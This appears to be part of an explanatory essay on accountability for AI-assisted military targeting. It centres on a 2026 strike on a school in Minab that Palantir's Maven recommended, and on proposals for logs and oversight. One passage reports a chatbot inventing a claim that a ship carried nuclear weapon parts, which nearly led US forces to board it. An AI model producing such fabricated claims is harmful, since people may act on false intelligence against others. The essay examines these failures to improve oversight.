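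The officials said some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven. These staff expected it to flag old records and contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site before the strike.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) also cites ignored warnings, but the officials' account differs slightly. They say an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The people who prepared the strike never received the note, so they could not have ignored it. It is not publicly known whether anyone else read it and failed to act.

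Palantir denies that its software was to blame, telling Bloomberg that there was no evidence of fault and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. The denial and the officials' account could both be true, because software can work as designed and still do less than its users expect.

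After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. The change suggests that such a check was practical, though it does not prove that the earlier version was faulty. It is the clearest public example of targeting software getting better at exposing weak evidence, and it apparently followed a disaster rather than an explainability requirement.

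The Pentagon itself has released very little. It opened an investigation into the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN). The same month, more than 120 House Democrats asked what part Maven had played. On 13 July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September a spokesperson said the investigation was continuing, although officials told Bloomberg the report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek, and appears not to have done so by early December.

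A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, and that it had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. That duty applies whether or not anyone uses AI.

An explanation of Maven's recommendation might not have prevented the strike on the school. The explanation "Listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility" would have accurately described the record and strengthened the case for striking. It would have been more useful to also show the date when someone last checked the site against a recent image.

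The officials' account also suggests that some of the staff who most needed a general understanding of Maven lacked it. If the officials are right, these staff wrongly believed that Maven would catch old records, and so did not have the "appropriate understanding" that the Pentagon's "traceable" principle had required for six years.

### What an investigator would need

An investigator could learn a lot about Minab from ordinary records, provided that somebody kept them and let her see them.

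| Question | Record that would help | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the site count as military? | The database entry, with its sources and the date of each check | Officials say that databases had listed it as military for years |
| Who knew that it had changed? | The analyst's note and a log of who opened it | Officials say that the note stayed in a separate system |
| Why did Maven recommend it? | The data that went in, the ranking criteria and the software versions | Only that Maven recommended it for the first day |
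| What did the approving officer see? | A copy of the screen, with times | Nothing |
| Who approved the strike, and after what checks? | The strike log and any legal advice | No name or record of the checks |

She might need an explanation of a model only for the third question. Even then, engineers could use stored inputs and software versions to rerun Maven with a newer image or without the old database entry, and see whether the recommendation changed. If a language model had contributed, she would also need the exact request and reply, because repeating the request might produce a different reply. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

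None of the public American, British or NATO policies on military AI expressly requires forces to keep all these records. General rules on government records and on preserving evidence of suspected war crimes can protect an existing log, but they do not require suppliers to build software that creates one. Classified rules or contract terms may require more.

### The case for existing oversight

Armed forces held people responsible for weapons long before anyone asked for explainable AI. A commander answers for each strike, rules of engagement set out who may approve what, and logs record the decision. One view is that explainability requirements only add paperwork to a system that already works, and could even give an officer someone else to blame.

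Past inquiries that did not depend on an explainability requirement offer some support. Investigators explained the *Yūgiri* accident, and a British board explained much of what went wrong when a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado in 2003. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Less than seven months later, US Central Command published a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages and disciplined 16 people.

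A person probably gave the final approval at Minab, too. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed so, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This was his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry. If he is right, a commander can be held responsible, but responsibility after a strike does not give the person approving it better information beforehand. The commander could have followed the rules of engagement carefully and still approved the strike on the school, because the record described it as a military site.

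Command responsibility is also less clear for drones that choose between targets. In an example from Tan, a brigade sends a swarm against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm hunts them one by one and makes an unlawful attack, it is uncertain whether the commander who approved the strike on the original formation is responsible. Logs would record what happened, but someone would still have to decide beforehand what the approval covered.

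The argument from logs is the strongest of the three, since investigators could use good logs to answer most of the questions about Minab. But logs provide oversight only when somebody outside the chain of command can use them. More than nine months after the strike, neither the public nor most of Congress appears to have the findings. Making Maven more explainable would not fix that delay, because its causes are political and institutional.

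### The September hearing and the Senate draft

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reported. The Minab strike is an example if, as Petraeus believes, someone approved it. No bill appears to have resulted directly from the hearing.

The main proposal came three months earlier, on 10 June, when the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill. According to Arms Control Today, the draft largely endorses autonomous weapons while setting rules for them. It draws mostly on a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and partly on one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*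 (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

The draft would make the senior review a legal requirement. Systems would also have to let operators supervise and stop them, give operators adequate monitoring data, and "maintain records of target selection data and logic". The record-keeping clause comes closer to meeting an investigator's needs than anything in Directive 3000.09, but it would still need to define "logic". For Phalanx, the word could mean the gun's rules and the crew's settings, but for the drone's neural network, a supplier might hand over a file of weights that nobody can interpret, unless the rule also required the stored frame, the scores and a way to rerun the network. The clause's application to Maven depends on how the final text defines the systems it covers.

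The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It might include an incident Torpey describes, in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran, and American forces nearly boarded the ship. A record of such cases could help other units avoid acting on similar mistakes.

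*U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reported in late October that Congress was considering safeguards while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pushed to adopt drones and AI faster. Vincent reported that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander for the new Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027. The Senate draft would require the department's operational test office to ensure that autonomous systems work as expected against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
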